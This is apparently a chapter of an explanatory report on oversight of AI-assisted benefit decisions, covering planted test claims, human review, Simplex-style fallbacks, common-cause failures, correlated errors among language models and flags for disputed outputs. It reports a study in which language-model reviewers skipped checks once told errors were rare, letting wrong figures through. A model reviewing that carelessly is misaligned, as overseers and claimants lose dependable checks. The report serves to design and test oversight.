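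### Planting test cases in live work

People may be more careful in an experiment than during routine work. Airports address this with Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts a fictitious image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag while a screener is checking luggage. If the screener reports the threat, a message explains that it was fictitious; if the screener lets the bag through, a message points out the miss. Managers learn how many threats each screener detects under normal working conditions, and screeners get practice with objects they almost never see.

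The benefits office could do something similar by adding two fictitious claims, each with a plausible but wrong recommendation, to the reviewers' queue each day for 20 working days. If reviewers corrected half of these 40 claims, the team's true correction rate would probably lie between about 35% and 65%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to compare individual reviewers. The office also needs to measure how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

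These test claims take up reviewers' time. During the three-day scanner fault, they would leave time for only 28 extra real claims a day, and the backlog would take about two and a half days longer to clear. The payment software must also identify and block the test claims, or the office will send money to people who don't exist.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. A misspelled street or an impossible birth date will show reviewers that a claim is a test. The safest source of test claims is old claims that the office decided wrongly and later corrected, with the personal details changed. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. The measured detection rate may therefore be higher than the rate for a fault that appears once a year.

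The office can test the referral rule and the reviewers together by putting the fictitious claims in at the start of the process. If the rule refers 60% of the wrong claims and reviewers correct half of those, the office fixes only 30% of all the wrong claims.

### Evidence, time and authority

A reviewer needs evidence that the fault has not affected, such as payslips or a phone call to the employer. A better display of the system's own steps is not enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a record of an agent's actions. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Missing information is especially hard to spot. A reviewer can check an earnings figure against a payslip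 but may not notice that the file should have mentioned a second job.

Reviewers may check cases differently from how the designers expected. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts had to oversee an AI that graded tests, but most began by grading all the tests themselves. This is slow, but it protects against automation bias because the reviewer reaches an independent answer. The office could reserve this method for the claims with the most at stake.

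Reviewers also check less when they think the system is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with language models as the reviewers. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, the models looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a fault would also leave them underestimating the error rate, since their trust comes from the months when the system worked. An alarm should therefore tell them what has gone wrong and roughly how many claims it affects.

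Authority means reviewers can change the amount, ask for documents or hold the claim without having to justify each disagreement to a manager who is counting completed cases. A reviewer who finds the same error in five claims should also be able to trigger a freeze, because otherwise the office will correct those five and keep issuing the rest.

Critics argue, with some evidence, that human review often fails to provide these conditions and merely puts a person's name on a machine's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, increased the racial disparity in them. *AI Consilium* cites trials in which physicians working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. Since many laws rely on human oversight, a reviewer who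 only approves recommendations could give the public false assurance.

Human reviewers do catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, reviewers relied on some wrong AI recommendations but caught most of them. People can also find evidence that the system lacks, for example by phoning an employer. Rahman's automated escalation stage could not do that, and it recovered nothing.

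Comparisons with a working model are also weak evidence about a broken one. A reviewer can add little to a model that is right 95% of the time, but after a fault the model may be right only half the time. This objection is only partly convincing, because many physicians in the planted-error trials followed the faulty advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. It makes sense for each office to measure the share of errors its own reviewers correct and to count on them for no more than that.

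The number of claims reviewers can decide without the system may fall over time. When the system settles 950 of 1,000 claims, reviewers rarely calculate an ordinary entitlement from scratch, and new staff may never have done it. There is little direct evidence of this effect. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports concerns that trainees may lose the habit of forming their own diagnoses, but it draws them largely from opinion pieces and surveys. Pilots practise flying by hand because they may suddenly have to, and reviewers could practise in a similar way. Every few months, they would decide a day's worth of claims from the forms and payslips, without seeing the system's recommendations. If they once handled 80 a day this way and now manage 60, the office should use 60 to calculate how long a backlog will last.

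## Falling back to a simpler executor

When a fault casts doubt on most of a day's claims, the reviewers at the benefits office cannot review them all. The office could instead hand the claims to a fallback executor, such as a set of rules that calculates the entitlement from payslips. Engineers have long used this arrangement in aircraft and industrial control. The evidence for AI-assisted decisions is thinner, and comes from a tax benchmark, a simulated chemical plant, a few digital-health trials and a review of scheduling systems.

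### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha (2001) described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A machine has a complex controller, which engineers cannot prove is free of faults, and a simple one, which they have verified but which performs worse. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still take over safely.

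The monitor therefore has to know from which states the simple controller can recover. For many machines, engineers can calculate this region from the equations of motion. Let x be the machine's deviations from its target, such as the tilt and speed of a balancing robot, and let P be a matrix that engineers derive from the machine and its simple controller. The region is then often an ellipsoid:

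xᵀPx ≤ 1

From any state inside the region, the simple controller returns the machine to its target without crossing a safety limit. The monitor keeps recalculating xᵀPx and switches to the simple controller before the value reaches 1, early enough that the complex controller can't push the machine out of the region between two checks. The monitor doesn't need to detect or diagnose a fault in the complex controller.

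Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. He also applies the idea to sorting a list. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, so it can try a fast but unverified sorting method first and run a slow, verified one if the check fails.

### Simpler executors for decisions about people

The benefits office could choose among several fallback executors, and each shares some parts with the main system:

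| Fallback executor | When it can help | What it still shares with the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that read the payslips | The model or the income table is faulty | The scanner and the database of benefit rules |
| The previous version of the model | An update broke the current version | The income table and probably much of the training data |
| A model from a second provider | The first provider is down | The income table and the retrieval step |
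| A fixed default, such as last month's amount | Almost everything else has failed | The payment service |

The office loses Simplex's main guarantee with all four, because it can't calculate a region in which the fallback is safe. A machine usually drifts towards its limits, which gives the monitor time to act, but one figure can make a claim wrong, for example if the stale table puts a claimant's earnings just above a threshold. The office also can't tell whether an entitlement is correct just by looking at it, whereas a program can check whether a list is sorted, so the office's monitors only estimate whether something is wrong.

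It is also unclear what "safe" means. If the office keeps paying last month's amount, the woman whose employer halved her hours gets too little, while a claimant who has just found a job gets money the office will later reclaim. In medicine, giving a drug and withholding it can both do harm.

Some weaker guarantees are still possible. Programmers can verify that a rule set applies the law correctly to the figures it receives, though not that the figures are right. The office can also favor mistakes it can undo. A provisional payment that it corrects the next month is probably the closest thing it has to a safe state, since the error is limited in size and duration. A claimant with no savings may still be unable to wait for the correction.

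### Retrying in place of a fallback

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* shows how an error can spread even after an attempted recovery. The experiment used 40 invented sales, many across borders. For each one, language-model agents had to classify the goods or services, decide which country's tax applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the buyer or the seller owed the tax.

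In four arrangements, coordinating software divided these steps among one, two, three or five agents. In a fifth, a single agent did everything without a coordinator. The experiment injected three faults:

- **Timeout.** An agent received its task, but its answer was lost.
- **Tool outage.** The rate lookup failed once in eight of the 40 cases and then worked again.
- **Wrong record.** A well-formed but false record replaced the result of one step.

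Each arrangement ran all 40 cases five times under each fault, for 3,000 runs in total. The table shows accuracy without a fault, then how much each fault changed accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of tokens used per case. Tokens are the units of text that providers charge for.

| Arrangement | Accuracy without a fault | Timeout | Tool outage | Wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | −2.0 points, −1,442 tokens | +2.5 points, +1,138 tokens | −19.5 points, +3,290 tokens |
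| One agent | 72.0% | +16.0 points, +21,793 tokens | −1.5 points, +660 tokens | −31.5 points, +5,735 tokens |
| Two agents | 83.0% | −2.0 points, +4,611 tokens | +1.0 point, +363 tokens | −48.5 points, +2,152 tokens |
| Three agents | 83.0% | +0.5 points, +4,433 tokens | +1.0 point, +622 tokens | −48.5 points, +3,111 tokens |
| Five agents | 77.0% | +0.5 points, −87 tokens | +4.0 points, +623 tokens | −46.0 points, +2,009 tokens |

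Chance could explain all the changes in accuracy except the 16-point gain and the five losses in the last column. The outage column is also a weak test because the fault affected only a fifth of the cases, so it could have lowered accuracy by at most 20 points.

The 16-point gain probably comes from extra attempts, since losing an answer should not itself make a system more accurate. After the timeout, the coordinating software made the agent redo the whole case, apparently about twice more, and kept a version that passed its checks. This used 2.9 times as many tokens as a normal run. A fairer baseline would give the fault-free system the same number of attempts.

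The wrong record did far more damage because it passed the checks. With a coordinator, between 88.5% and 92.5% of runs ended in an answer that satisfied every check, but only 34% to 46% of those answers were right. The system replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but often this didn't help because the replacement was wrong too or later steps had already used the false one. The single agent without a coordinator lost the least, but partly because the injector altered its record only after the agent had finished all the other steps.

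The study calls these responses "localized fallback", but the same model did the retrying, so they provide little evidence about falling back to a simpler executor. A fixed rule engine could have served as one, since it produced the correct answer to every case, but the experiment used it only to mark the agents' work. The cases were invented and had complete data, which suits a rule engine unusually well, and real invoices would be harder for it.

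The timeout results come from a second attempt. In the first, a bug in the test software kept the agent from receiving its task, so every retry started from an empty conversation and every run failed. The researcher fixed the bug, reran this part of the experiment and reported only the new results. Without the fix, the study would have suggested that runs never recover from a timeout.

Another mistake in the same study was a silent fallback. Someone had skipped the prompt-tuning step, and the test software used the untuned prompt without reporting it. The software now stops with an error instead. A benefits office should also make fallbacks visible, by recording which executor made each decision. Otherwise, a fallback that works tolerably well could run for weeks before anyone learns that the main system is down.

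### Fallbacks in a simulated chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated acetone plant. The agent proposes actions such as starting a standby pump or cutting the feed. Ordinary controllers keep temperatures and liquid levels near their targets, and 11 protective interlocks can override any command. The agent can therefore fail without disabling these simpler layers, as in Simplex.

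The researchers compared five ways of checking an action before it took effect. The agent could propose up to four actions. If none passed, most versions sent no new command and left the plant to its controllers and interlocks. The version that simulated the next 30 minutes could still use the best rejected action if the simulation showed it would do better than no action.

They ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table gives the number of stops for two of the four models, in runs where the agent acted only on new warning signs:

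| Check on each proposal | If no proposal passes | Stops with GPT-5 nano | Stops with Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | No new command | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | Best proposal, if better than no action | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | No new command | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | No new command | 7 | 9 |

The other two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight stops with every check. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little, but Llama, the smallest model, improved from 13 to 7. When one pump failed, the agent did nothing without a check, but with the rule check it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the agent had to fill in may have guided it to a useful action, in which case the improvement did not come from blocking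 bad ones.

Sending no new command was sometimes better than acting. In another set of runs, a drum was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the simulation, compared with 46 minutes without the agent. An office that hastily improvises a replacement for a suspect model could make the same kind of mistake.

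In the four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, no single action that the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a fallback also needs a response, such as a controlled shutdown, for cases it can't handle. At the benefits office, the equivalent would be holding the claim.

The simulation cannot show whether the agent would have acted in time, because the researchers paused the plant while the agent was deciding. One of the pump failures stops an unattended plant 6.9 minutes after the failure begins. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 6.75 minutes per decision. In a separate test, the monitor needed up to two minutes to detect that failure, so in a running plant the decision would probably have come too late.

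### Fallbacks in live use

Oralytics, the digital-health study mentioned earlier, encouraged people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. When data were missing, according to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, the system fell back to choosing at random among the available options with equal probability. Participants still got a decision, though not a personalised one, and the researchers still got a complete set of data. The paper doesn't report how often the system used this fallback or how it affected people's brushing.

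Random choice works here because an unnecessary prompt does almost no harm, but nobody would accept it for deciding a benefit claim. The choice of fallback depends heavily on how much harm a wrong decision can do.

HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged physical activity, shows why a fallback needs good records. When a participant's step count arrived late, the algorithm used an estimate. The real counts later overwrote these estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made certain decisions. If the benefits office estimates earnings while its table is out of date, it should keep those estimates after the real figures arrive so that it can explain past decisions to claimants who appeal.

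Factories and computing centres increasingly use machine learning to decide which job runs when. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, reviewed 148 works and found clearer evidence of fallback mechanisms than of complete, timely recovery. One study defined a simple backup method, but its tests never triggered it. In another, a conventional solver took over when it rejected a learned proposal, but only for part of the problem. A third described planners who corrected schedules in daily operation, but did not report how often they did so or whether they finished on time.

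Liu and colleagues chose these works to cover a range of designs, so the review can't show how common the gap is in practice. Their standard for a fallback is still useful. It requires a trigger, enough capacity to produce an alternative, a new check of that alternative, and evidence that all this happens before the deadline. A benefits office that has only written the payslip rules meets none of these requirements.

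### When the fallback fails too

A fallback adds little if whatever breaks the main executor also breaks the fallback. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which comes from the safety analysis of nuclear reactors. Suppose each of two executors fails on a given day with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a cause that affects both. The chance that both fail is:

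P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01² = 0.0001, or about one eleventh as high. With 250 working days a year, both executors would fail about once in 40 years if their failures were independent, and about once in 3.7 years if β = 0.1.

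Shared causes account for more than 90% of that risk, so adding a third executor with the same shared causes would reduce the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Lowering β to 0.01, for example by giving the fallback its own data source, would reduce it to 0.0002. If the income table is stale and the fallback reads the same table, β is effectively 1 and the fallback gives no protection.

β is hard to estimate. Makers of industrial equipment can use long failure records, but a benefits office might see only a few serious failures a year. The office would do better to list everything the two executors share, then break each shared item in a test.

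*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* describes a failure in MiWaves, a digital-health trial aimed at reducing cannabis use. The algorithm and the software that delivered its messages ran on the same machine without any separation, competed for memory, and eventually both crashed. A fallback on that machine would presumably have failed too.

The UK's flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023 had far larger consequences. It did not involve AI, but the backup failed in a way that could easily happen in a decision system. The software that processes flight plans for NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, thousands of miles apart, had the same code. The software could not work out which part of the route crossed UK airspace, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data.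 The backup then took over, processed the same plan and shut down too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The backup protected against a broken computer, but it ran the same software on the same input, so it failed too. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower. Controllers had about four hours of stored data, but automatic processing was out for about six. The independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found in its 2024 final report that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers.

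The software had already processed more than 15 million plans, so there was little reason to expect the failure from its record. Before starting the fallback, a decision system could reduce this risk by setting aside the input that stopped the main executor. At the benefits office, one strange claim would then wait for a reviewer while the fallback processed the other 949.

A second AI provider may fail at the same time as the first, even though it has its own models and software. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reportedly had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. The overlap alone doesn't establish a shared cause, since the outages could have coincided by chance, or users leaving one service could have overloaded another. An outage of a chat website also doesn't necessarily affect the separate connection that an office's software would use. Before relying on a second provider, the office should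 find out which cloud and network companies both providers depend on. Even if the two providers never go down together, their models may make the same mistakes.

### Testing the fallback

The tester should measure switching time from the moment the fault begins, because decisions can go wrong before the alarm sounds. Suppose a lookup times out after two minutes and the software tries three times before it switches. Each affected claim then waits six minutes, and since the office receives an automated claim about every 30 seconds, about 12 claims are waiting by the time the fallback starts. To measure this delay, the tester has to let each call hang for the full two minutes. The VAT experiment could not measure it because, to save time, it triggered its timeouts immediately.

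**Accuracy.** The fallback has to be more accurate than the faulty main system. Suppose 850 of the 950 automated claims come from employees, and the payslip rules decide 96% of these correctly. For the other 100, which come from self-employed people, the rules estimate income from bank statements and decide 70% correctly. The rules would make 34 + 30 = 64 wrong decisions a day. In the earlier example, the stale table caused only 38, of which 30 were among the 60 claims where the payslip contradicted the table.

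| What the office does | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| Carries on with the stale table | 38 |
| Uses the payslip rules for all 950 claims | 64 |
| Uses the payslip rules only for the 60 contradicted claims | about 10 |

Switching the right 60 claims to the fallback would prevent most of the errors, but switching every claim would make matters worse. At 50 units of harm per wrong decision, switching those 60 would result in about 520 units of harm, compared with 640 for freezing them. The office can estimate these error rates by running the fallback on old claims with known answers. It should repeat the test whenever the law changes, since programmers may update the main system and forget the fallback's rules, which almost never run.

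**Fairness.** The payslip rules are right 93% of the time overall, but self-employed people file 11% of the claims and would receive 47% of the errors. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for each group whose documents or circumstances the fallback may handle badly. If accuracy is much lower for one group, the office could hold that group's claims or send them to reviewers instead of using the fallback.

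Sending all 100 self-employed claims to reviewers each day would fill their 30 spare places and add 70 claims to the backlog. A test with a handful of claims would not reveal this, so the tester should put a full day's claims through the fallback at the pace of the busiest hour and count how many it refuses. If the fallback is a second provider, the office also needs to check that its contract allows this volume at short notice, because other customers may be switching at the same time.

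A system that returns to the main executor as soon as one check passes may switch back and forth repeatedly. The chemical plant's interlocks avoid this with a gap between two thresholds. One interlock turns off the reactor's heating at 348 kelvin and can be reset only after the temperature has fallen below 345. The benefits office could switch to the payslip rules after one failed update but return to the income table only after three good ones. To test this, the office should make the table fresh one night and stale the next. Once it has switched back, it should recalculate the claims that the fallback decided and correct any errors.

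## Flagging disputed outputs

The benefits office may have reason to doubt a decision on a claim, whether it came from the main system or a fallback. It can then issue the decision with a disputed flag to warn later users. Evidence on whether systems can identify disputed outputs comes mostly from benchmark questions and programming experiments. There is very little evidence on what happens to a flag afterwards.

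### Two sources of dispute

A dispute can start inside the system, when two executors give different answers or an answer conflicts with its evidence. Suppose the main model calculates an award of 430 a month for a claimant, but the payslip rules give 610. Software can detect the difference before the decision letter goes out.

The person affected can also raise a dispute. The woman whose employer halved her hours sees the old earnings figure in her letter and objects. She has information that no part of the system holds, so she can expose an error that every executor shares. By then, however, the decision has taken effect, and she has to understand the letter well enough to find the mistake. Claimants who receive too much have little reason to complain, so many overpayments will go unchallenged.

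According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), an organisation can have a complete technical record of an action while the affected person has no notice of it, no identifier for it and no way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only one clearly showed a way to contest an action. The audit covers only public documents, so some of these systems may have challenge procedures that the documents don't describe.

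The office should record which source raised each flag. Software can clear its own flags after a rerun, but a claimant's challenge should stay open until someone has given her a reasoned answer.

### Comparing two computations

In redundant computation, two executors process the same case separately, and a comparator checks whether their results match. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs produced different results. A mismatch between two results doesn't show which one is wrong, so both systems went to a safe state. With three or more results, a system can take a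 majority vote.

The comparator needs a tolerance, or it will flag differences in rounding. Language models can also express the same answer in different words. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which a whole panel of models agreed on an answer that the benchmark marked wrong. In two of them, the answer was right but written in an unexpected form. The benefits office would do better to compare the amount and the rule applied than to compare the text of two letters.

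The executors should also answer before they see each other's work, because discussion can remove useful disagreement. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites a study of medical cases by Gu and colleagues in which groups of agents suppressed correct minority opinions in 24% to 38% of cases.

### Programs that fail together

Comparing outputs catches the most errors when executors fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed on the million tests, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of them.

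Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 tests on which two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

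In some of the 1,255 tests, the programs may have failed in different ways, which a comparison would still catch. Knight and Leveson also cautioned that their result came from one application and didn't mean the method never works. Some supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometric mistake, and switching to another agent or programming language did not prevent it.

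A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on each one.

### What a repeated error costs

Suppose a main model decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A checking model decides the same cases, and the office flags every disagreement. An error escapes only if the checking model repeats the same wrong answer:

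errors flagged = errors × (1 − share repeated)

If the checking model repeats 5% of the errors, disagreement flags 950 of them. If it repeats 60%, disagreement flags only 400.

The checking model also raises false flags when it is wrong and the main model is right. Suppose it makes 1,000 errors. In the 5% example, the main model might also be wrong in 100 of those cases, with the same wrong answer in half of them. The other 900 errors would produce false flags. In the 60% example, the main model is also wrong in 600 of the cases, and the other 400 errors produce false flags.

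The table uses the same costs as before (50 units for a wrong decision and 4 for a review) and assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

| | No checking model | 5% repeated | 60% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 0 | 950 | 400 |
| Errors missed | 1,000 | 50 | 600 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 0 | 900 | 400 |
| Total cost | 50,000 | 9,900 | 33,200 |

The checking model is worth having in both examples, but an office that assumes 5% when the true figure is 60% will miss twelve times as many errors as it expects. The office couldn't tell this from the number of flags, which falls from 1,850 to 800 and could easily look like an improvement. Even at the lower rate, the model would flag 76 of the office's 950 automated claims a day, and the reviewers can check only 30.

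### How often language models repeat an error

Recent measurements suggest that 60% is realistic for strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 benchmark examples. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With only two options, models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. For two models with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ:

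share repeated = p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

If the models had failed independently, each would have repeated only 8% of another's errors. Using a checking model from a different provider may not help much, because models from different providers were about as correlated in their errors as models from the same provider.

A weaker checking model makes different errors, but also more of them. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and the small models were right 66% of the time. By a similar calculation, a small model would repeat about 43% of a leading model's errors and reject about a third of its correct choices.

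When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. These figures exclude cases where the checking model is right. If the checking model were wrong on half of the main model's errors and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would repeat 30% of the main model's errors.

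The choice of models can greatly affect how many of the main model's errors the checking model repeats. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. In four example pairs on difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2% to 47%. If both models in a pair had the same error rate, the checking model would repeat between 2% and 4% of the main model's errors in the best pair and between 47% and 64% in the worst.

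Multiple-choice tests may overstate how much errors overlap. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced the largest part of the shared error pattern in its data to a preference for certain answer letters. Benefits decisions have no answer letters, so the office should measure that overlap on its own past claims.

Models also shared errors on real medical cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems 32 unusual patient cases. A majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray. Ordinary cases would probably produce fewer shared errors. Asking the models how confident they are may not expose these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that GPT and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

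More models can help if the office flags every dissent instead of taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of them. Flagging every dissent would have marked all of these questions, which make up about 90% of the vote's errors, but also many questions that the majority got right.

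An agreement check cannot find an error that every executor makes. *LLMs as a Jury* includes a chemistry problem on which all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A stale income table that every executor reads also causes a shared error that the check misses.

### An appeals system that disputes its own answers

Seck tested Cognitive Core on appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. The system splits its reasoning into separate steps, including one that argues against the draft answer and a later one that decides whether to release the answer or hold it for a person. Seck compared it with two simpler methods, ReAct, which used one prompt, and Plan-and-Solve, which used two.

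The experiment had only 11 cases. The paper's overall figures also disagree with its case-by-case results, which show one more error for each system:

| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 91% (10 of 11) | 55% (6 of 11) | 45% (5 of 11) |
| Correct in the case-by-case results | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Reported silent errors | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors in the case-by-case results | 0 | 6 | 7 |
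| Cases held for a person | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A silent error here is a wrong decision that takes effect without being flagged for review. Seck defines governability as the property that "errors are flagged before execution rather than executing silently", and argues that it may matter more to institutions than accuracy does.

The zero depends heavily on how many cases went to people. Cognitive Core held seven of the 11, including both of its errors. Choosing seven at random would include both errors 38% of the time:

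7/11 × 6/10 ≈ 0.38

The two simpler methods had no option to request a review, so they could not flag any of their errors. A fairer test would let each method refer the same number of cases. At Cognitive Core's rate, the benefits office would refer 636 of its 1,000 daily claims to reviewers, who can handle only 80 a day.

Seck graded the answers before any human review, so referrals don't explain the difference in accuracy. The structured steps may therefore have helped, but Seck chose the cases to expose weaknesses that the system was designed to address, and 11 cases are too few to estimate its accuracy.

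One case shows both the value and the risk of having a system challenge its own answers. Cognitive Core first reached the correct answer, which was to approve part of the treatment. After its own challenge raised an objection, it wrongly changed the answer to approve all of the treatment. The new answer also failed the challenge, so the system sent the case to a person. That person would need to see the first answer as well as the final one.

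### The life of a flag

The person or system that raises a flag should state the conflict precisely. "Earnings disputed: table 1,800, payslip 900" is much more useful to a reviewer than "low confidence". If the flag affects a payment, the claimant should hear about it too.

The flag should be in the same record as the disputed value, with its source, its date and the person responsible for resolving it. It should also list the uses it blocks. For example, an office could still pay a claimant a provisional amount but suspend any attempt to reclaim money from her. A comment in a notes field can't block these uses, because other software won't read it.

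A disputed entitlement may go to the payment service, the unit that reclaims overpayments, next month's calculation and the next model's training data. Every copy needs the flag, and so does any figure calculated from it. One safe design leaves the ordinary amount field empty and puts the figure in a separate "disputed amount" field, so that software that doesn't recognise the flag stops with an error instead of treating the amount as settled.

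A flag is resolved when a person or an independent check confirms or corrects the disputed value. Each flag needs a deadline, since people will learn to ignore flags that stay open for months.

To correct a disputed value downstream, the office sends the result to everyone who received the value, then reverses any action they took because of it. It can do this only if it kept a list of recipients.

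### Two legal models

EU and US law both contain a version of the disputed flag. Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people restrict the use of their personal data while they contest its accuracy. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute entries in their credit files.

| | GDPR | US credit reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Use during the dispute | The organisation may store the data but otherwise needs the person's consent or a specific ground, such as a legal claim | Lenders can still see and use the entry |
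| Time limit | As long as the organisation needs to verify accuracy | The credit agency normally has 30 days to investigate |
| Notice to later users | The organisation must tell recipients about the restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The company that supplied the entry must report the dispute, and the agency must note it in later reports |
| End of the dispute | The organisation must tell the person before it lifts the restriction | The agency corrects or deletes anything inaccurate or unverifiable; if the dispute remains, the person may add a short statement |
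| Copies already sent | The organisation must tell recipients about corrections, with the same exceptions | If the person asks, the agency must notify certain recent recipients of a deletion or dispute |

The GDPR model limits what an organisation can do with a disputed figure, while the US model mainly adds a warning for the next reader. Either can disadvantage the person who raised the dispute. If the benefits office can't use a claimant's disputed earnings figure, it may be unable to calculate her payment, although she could consent to a provisional one. Under the US model, a lender may treat the dispute itself as a reason for caution and delay a loan.

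Article 18 also covers only personal data. An earnings figure clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a claimant can use this right to contest the entitlement a model calculated from that figure. An office that wants to flag disputed decisions as well as disputed data would need its own rule.

### Testing whether a flag works

To test its flags, the office could put 20 fictitious claims with known conflicts through a copy of its system. In each, the payslip shows earnings of 900 and the income table shows 1,800. The tester then follows each claim through four checks:

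1. **The flag appears.** The tester also runs the same claims without the conflict, to count false flags.
2. **The flag survives export.** The tester opens the copy that each later user receives. Some flags should go up after the export, since a claimant's challenge usually arrives after other offices have the figure.
3. **The flag changes what the next user does.** Half of the staff who reclaim overpayments receive the flagged claims, and the other half receive the same claims without flags. If both groups demand repayment equally often, the flag has no effect.
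4. **The correction arrives.** The tester resolves each dispute in the claimant's favour and checks that every copy shows the new amount.

Suppose the flag appears on 18 of the 20 claims, remains after export on 14 and changes the next user's action on 7. The office could report a detection rate of 90%, but the flag would have protected only 35% of the claimants. The third check, whether the flag changes the user's action, is especially easy to overlook, but it is needed because users may notice a flag and not act on it, like the experts in *EduPanel*.

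The tester should also give every executor the same wrong earnings figure. The executors will probably agree, so no disagreement flag will appear, and only a challenge can expose the error. Someone who hasn't worked on the system should then play the claimant, using only the decision letter. If the letter doesn't show the earnings figure or explain how to contest it, that person won't be able to flag the error.

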